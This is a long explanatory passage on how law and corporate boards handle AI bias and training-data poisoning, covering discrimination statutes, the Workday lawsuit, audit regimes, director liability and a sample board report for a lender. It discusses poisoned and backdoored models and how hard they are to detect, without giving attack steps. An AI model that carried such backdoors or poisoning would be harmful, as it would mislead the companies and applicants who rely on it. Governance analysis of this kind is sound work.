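The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but older civil rights laws apply to automated decisions as they do to human ones. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Title VII prohibits intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. Unintended bias usually falls under disparate impact. An applicant might also be able to bring a disparate impact claim if an outsider had poisoned the employer's hiring model, since the applicant would not have to prove that the employer intended the result.

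In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in April 2026 under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers such claims.

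An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue, and a later administration could resume enforcement. States can also enforce their own laws.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had not tested its underwriting model for disparate impact. The model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. No court ruled on the allegations, but Earnest also agreed to improve its controls and testing.

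### State AI laws

Several states have gone further than the federal government, and their laws differ a good deal.

| Law | Who must follow it | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | Employers and their agents | Avoid discriminatory automated decisions and keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Avoid AI with a discriminatory effect and tell workers when AI is used | In force since January 2026 |
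| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developers and deployers | Do not build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | Replaces a broader 2024 law; starts January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
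| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Starts January 2027 |

Under the Texas law, disparate impact alone does not prove intent. An employer with an accidentally biased hiring model could therefore break the Illinois law but not the Texas one. In California, an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a lawsuit.

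The frontier AI laws cover few companies, but SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect the parameters of unreleased models from unauthorised modification, which would include model poisoning by an employee.

In December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't suspend those laws, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

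### Can a software vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed Derek Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the agent of employers that had handed it work they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort candidates but which does not recommend or reject anyone. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency.

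In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed, on a preliminary basis, as a nationwide collective action open to applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, so the collective could be very large.

Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated, which the company denies, and neither binds other courts. But they show that vendors, as well as their customers, may face such claims. An employer remains responsible for its hiring even if a vendor acting as its agent is also liable.

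### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must get an independent audit of the software every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, using the ratio explained earlier, but does not cover age or disability.

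The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 complies by publishing that figure, although a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination claim. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For a study released in 2024 by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and each employer decides whether its own tool substantially assists the decision. An employer that keeps a person nominally in charge can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

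The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints works badly when applicants don't know that software assessed them.

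### Bank supervisors' guidance on models

From 2011, US banks followed joint guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The guidance called for people independent of the developers to challenge each model. Many companies outside banking copied the approach.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced its 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance for national banks and withdrew several older documents, including one from 1997 on credit-scoring models. The new guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring and vendor products, but the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

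The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts loan decisions, although the language model may be harder to test. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of such systems. Until they issue something more specific, supervisors can still act under general safety rules, and a bank would do well to validate its language models anyway.

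### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK has no general AI statute. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, unless the organisation can show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.

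South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It treats recruitment and loan screening as "high-impact" uses, for which companies must manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

### Which laws reach poisoning?

Courts have dealt with biased models but have almost no case law on poisoned ones, partly because of a lack of confirmed cases and partly because poisoning rarely leaves someone in a position to sue. An applicant rejected by a biased model knows about the rejection, can compare results with other people's and has a law to sue under. When a model is poisoned, the main victim may be the company itself, which may never find out, and an attacker who posted text on the web may be impossible to identify. A company that suffers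 an attack may still have duties under laws that don't mention poisoning.

Under the EU's data protection rules, unlawfully altering personal data counts as a breach, and a company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An intruder who changed the labels on 500 loan applicants' records could trigger this duty without stealing anything. EU banks must also report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which can cover the fraud detector that the AI Act leaves out.

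From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to newly marketed products, including software. People will be able to claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability merely because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it could help a patient injured by a medical device trained on poisoned data but not an applicant refused a loan by a biased model.

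Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers unauthorised events on or through a company's information systems that threaten the integrity of its information. That description fits an intruder tampering with training data, but it fits less well if the company collected a poisoned web page itself, because nobody broke into its systems.

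## What should a board ask for and decide?

A board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and decides how much risk the company may take, while managers run the company day to day. At the lender, for example, managers would scan the downloaded model, check the labels and correct a biased score. The board would decide whether the model may approve or refuse loans by itself, and how large a gap between groups the lender will tolerate before it stops using the model.

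Guy Gecht, who chairs Logitech's board, takes a similar view in McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, a panel discussion held with the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). He sees the board's job as making sure that the company moves fast enough to benefit from AI, with clear limits where failure is unacceptable, rather than managing AI.

### When are directors personally liable?

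Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts recognise a duty of oversight known as the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company.

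The shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the judge in the Caremark case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

Shareholder suits against directors do best when the board had no system for overseeing a central risk. After listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a suit against the company's directors could go ahead. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report on food safety. In September 2025 a lower court let most of a similar claim continue against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker. Jessica Bonadurer, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, reports that they allegedly failed to set up and maintain systems for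 overseeing compliance with drug regulations.

Few of these claims have reached a trial. Meta's shareholders sued its directors and officers over the company's handling of users' data, an $8 billion claim according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They settled for $190 million in July 2025, during the trial, according to Scott+Scott's *Meta Platforms, Inc. (f/k/a Facebook, Inc.)*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers. The Blue Bell case became the first to complete a trial, in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written before any ruling, predicted that the directors would probably win, although testimony had raised doubts about how the company monitored warnings.

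An August 2026 ruling shows how much a working oversight system protects directors. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight in January 2024. Workers had removed the plug's bolts for a repair without recording it and had not put them back. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reports that the shareholders filled 95 pages with routine board reports and argued that the directors had ignored the warnings in them. The court took the same reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job, and noted that they had agreed to slow production for safety. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represents Boeing, stress in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* the value of written records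 of what the board and managers did after each warning.

By May 2026 no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The closest case is a suit that an Adobe shareholder filed in a federal court in California in April 2026, alleging that 14 current and former directors and officers knowingly let the company train small language models on pirated books. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' liability, expects the defendants to seek dismissal and warns that claims of AI bias could lead to similar suits. The Adobe suit concerns copyright and directors who allegedly knew of the problem, so it offers little guidance on directors who never learned that someone had poisoned their company's data.

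Bias probably exposes directors to more legal risk than poisoning does. As Larkin and colleagues explain, Delaware lets directors use their judgement about business risks but gives them no discretion to break the law. A lending model that discriminates may break the law, so a board that knew and did nothing would be in a weak position. A company whose model an outsider has poisoned is usually a victim. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a Caremark claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. This comparison is an inference, since no Delaware court had applied either argument to an AI model by the time Bongiorno and colleagues wrote.

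British directors have a statutory duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and carelessness can breach it. But shareholders there rarely sue on a company's behalf.

### What guidance for directors recommends

*How AI Impacts Board Readiness for Oversight of Cybersecurity and AI Risks* (Touhill, Kenyon and Sanna, 2025), part of NACD's March 2025 AI supplement to its cyber-risk handbook, describes data poisoning as a legitimate threat. It recommends that boards make sure their companies check whether suppliers have the right to use their data and protect it properly. Suppliers should also disclose which AI models they have built into their products. The company's lawyers should work out what it could owe if a supplier's provenance controls fail, and the board should hire an independent technical adviser.

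These steps would help the lender learn what it has bought, but checking data rights mainly protects against copyright and privacy claims. A supplier can own every record it sells and still deliver poisoned ones. Touhill and colleagues also recommend estimating AI risk in financial terms, and one of them works for Safe Security, which sells software for this. For poisoning, such estimates would be largely guesswork, because the known incidents include no measured losses.

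*How AI Will Impact Cybersecurity Regulatory and Disclosure Matters* (Badanes, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) warns that models can inherit bias from training data and advises companies to tune them often so that they stay within "expected risk tolerances". It doesn't suggest what those tolerances might be or which groups to compare. It also recommends a "kill switch" for any high-risk model that a company can't bring back within its limits. For the switch to work, a lender that handles 1,000 applications a week would also need a way to process them without the model.

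The UK Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, revised in 2025, is mostly a list of questions under 12 principles. The more useful questions include whether the company has an up-to-date inventory of its AI systems, including those inside suppliers' products, whether it has a record of the datasets its suppliers used, and whether it can pause a system if it discovers bias after launch. The institute also wants boards to keep a final veto over any AI system.

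The institute gives much less detailed advice on poisoning. It lists "training data contamination" as a security risk but doesn't explain the term or recommend a check. It suggests quality measures for data and bias, and thresholds for acting when a system gets worse, but gives no example of either. Directors who ask only whether thresholds exist may not learn whether the thresholds are sensible.

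The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for boards of medium and large organisations, recommends that boards receive formal reports on cyber risk at least every quarter, with clear measures and an agreed tolerance for each. The code covers cyber risk in general, so a board would have to work out for itself what to measure for training data or bias.

### What companies disclose

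US listed companies have to describe their main risks in an annual filing. The share of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI there rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* by The Conference Board, a research organisation whose members are mostly large companies. Its later release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, puts the share at 83%. The Conference Board's count includes robotics and other automation, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025), so some of these companies may not be describing the kind of model discussed here.

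The number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year, still fewer than a third, according to a study by Autonomy, a British research institute, cited in Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*. The Conference Board's summary has no separate category for data poisoning, but it lists 40 companies that fear AI will strengthen cyberattacks and 18 that worry about weaknesses at suppliers. Some of those companies may have had poisoning in mind.

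Disclosure is weak evidence that a board is paying attention. A company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue when the risk happens, and lawyers copy wording that other companies already use. In Goodwin's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025), a partner at the law firm says that a company now risks being the outlier if it doesn't mention AI.

A useful question is who on the board is responsible for overseeing AI. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, found that 54% of the S&P 100 disclosed some form of board oversight of AI and 45% disclosed an AI policy, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). The number of S&P 500 companies that had given a committee this job more than tripled in 2025, according to figures from the accounting firm EY in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025). Companies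 usually choose the audit committee. Some companies may oversee AI without disclosing it, so these figures probably understate how many do.

Surveys of directors suggest that much of this oversight is new. Badanes and colleagues report that only 28% of respondents to an NACD survey regularly discussed AI at board meetings. In the UK institute's March 2025 survey of nearly 700 directors and business leaders, half said that their organisation used AI, and a quarter were concerned that it had no AI policy, strategy or data governance framework. In both surveys, the people most interested in AI may have been the most likely to respond.

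Numbers from people who sell advice or software need more checking. In McKinsey's panel, a partner at the firm claimed, without giving a source, that fewer than 25% of boards look at cybersecurity measures related to business impact.

### Have a quarter of companies been poisoned?

IO (formerly ISMS.online), a British company that sells compliance software, reported in 2025 that 26% of the organisations in its survey had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. This widely quoted figure is based on responses from about 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US.

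If that were right, about 780 of these organisations would have been poisoned within 12 months. Companies often keep attacks quiet, but even if only one case in 50 had become public, there would be about 16 known victims from that year among the surveyed organisations alone. Only a handful of cases from the past decade are public, and most involved web pages or assistants' memory rather than training data.

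The managers could also report only what they had noticed. Even specialists with access to a model's files miss many backdoors, and most companies don't look for them. Many respondents probably counted something other than poisoning, such as prompt injection, faulty records or a suspicious file that a filter had stopped. The survey shows that security managers are worried about poisoning, but a board shouldn't use it to estimate how often poisoning happens.

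### A one-page report for the lender's board

Managers could give the lender's board a single page each quarter. The numbers in this one are invented.

| Measure | This quarter | Board's limit | Decision for the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use, by consequence of error | 4 high, 9 medium, 22 low | No high-consequence model without board approval | A recruitment tool inside purchased software has no approval. Approve it or switch it off? |
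| High-consequence models with full provenance | 2 of 4 | All, unless the board grants an exception | The loan assistant's exception is expiring. Renew it, or pay for a better-documented model? |
| Working days to roll back the loan assistant, when last tested | 9 | 2 | Pay for a faster process, or accept the delay? |
| Qualified applicants approved, men and women | 81% and 74%, a gap of 7 points (margin of error 5) | 5 points | Suspend the assistant's drafts until managers have corrected the gap? |
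| Qualified applicants approved, ethnic majority and minorities | 79% and 75%, a gap of 4 points (margin of error 9) | 5 points | Pay for a larger test? |
| Open supplier exceptions | 5, of which 2 are overdue | None overdue | A labelling contractor won't identify its workers. Extend its deadline, or stop using its records? |

A model is high-consequence if its mistakes could seriously harm a person or the company, such as a model that helps to refuse loans or block payments. A tool that summarises meetings would normally be low-consequence. The inventory has already helped managers discover that the personnel department's new software ranks job applicants.

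Full provenance means managers can name the original model and its publisher, list the training datasets, identify who labelled the records and produce a log of changes. The lender's downloaded model will probably never qualify, because its publisher hasn't disclosed the training data. The board can still accept it on conditions, for example that a loan officer decides every case.

The rollback figure should come from a real test in which staff restore the earlier model, its instructions and the retrieval store. Suppose each application takes staff an extra 30 minutes without the assistant. At 200 applications a day, that is 100 extra hours of work a day, so a two-day rollback adds 200 hours and a nine-day one adds 900. Managers facing 900 extra hours may be tempted to keep a suspect model running.

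The margins of error matter as much as the gaps. Managers calculated both gaps from the lender's fixed test set of 2,000 applications, of which 1,000 deserved approval, 600 from men and 400 from women. With samples that small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The board should decide in advance whether its limit applies to the best estimate. Otherwise, it will be tempted to pick the more convenient reading afterwards.

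Only 100 of the qualified applicants came from ethnic minorities. The 4-point gap is within the limit, but the test was too small to show whether the model treats minority applicants fairly. Adding about 800 of them, half of them qualified, would cut the margin of error to between 4 and 5 points. Staff would need 200 hours to agree on the right answers, at 15 minutes per applicant.

Two familiar measures, the number of poisoning attacks detected and overall accuracy, are deliberately left out. The number of attacks detected would be zero in most quarters whether the models were clean or the lender had failed to notice an attack, and overall accuracy would look healthy in both cases.

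The board also has to decide which problems can't wait for its next quarterly meeting. Some legal deadlines for reporting an incident are only days long, and 53% of directors surveyed by the magazine Corporate Board Member don't often receive real-time data between meetings. The lender's board could give one executive the power to switch off any model immediately, and require that person to tell the committee chair within a day.

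### Does this belong at board level?

Most boards have few directors who know much about AI. According to The Conference Board, 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, compared with 51% for technology expertise. In a survey that the Society for Corporate Governance published in June 2026, 23% of respondents rated their boards as highly AI literate.

The decisions on the lender's page are mostly about money, fairness and how much risk to accept, which directors already deal with. A director can ask why a rollback takes nine days without understanding backdoors. Gecht thinks it is unrealistic to expect every director to be highly technical, and that it is enough for the board as a whole to keep up. Directors have more trouble judging whether a number is meaningful, because the managers who supply it are also judged by it. That is the best argument for NACD's independent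 adviser, who should have no stake in the models or the software that monitors them.

The report could also become a formality. Boeing's board received many reports on safety and manufacturing, and a plane still left the factory without the bolts in its door plug. The reports protected the directors in court but did not prevent the accident. Managers can also meet the report's limits without reducing any risk. If the limits apply only to high-consequence models, the easiest way to meet them is to reclassify a model as medium-consequence.

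Spot checks would make this harder. Each quarter the lender's internal auditors could choose one figure without warning and reproduce it themselves, or review how managers had classified a sample of models. The board could also compare each report with what it decided last time. If the rollback time has been over the limit for a year and directors have neither paid for an improvement nor changed the limit, the report isn't affecting their decisions. These checks would not reveal a well-hidden backdoor, even if every figure were accurate.

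The strongest objection, which applies to poisoning but not to bias, is that confirmed cases of poisoned commercial models are hard to find, while criminals steal passwords and hold companies' files to ransom every day. A board with an hour for cyber risk could reasonably spend most of it on other threats. But almost everything on the lender's page is useful for other reasons. A quick rollback helps after a faulty update, and provenance records help in a copyright dispute like Adobe's. A separate quarterly report on poisoning would be hard to justify, but one extra question about data suppliers takes little time.

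Bias deserves more of the board's time than data poisoning wherever a model affects people's jobs, credit or health care, because researchers have documented bias in systems already in use and the company now has legal duties. A firm that uses AI only to draft emails and summarise meetings needs less oversight. Its audit committee could review the inventory of AI uses once a year, mainly to check that nobody has started using AI for something more serious.
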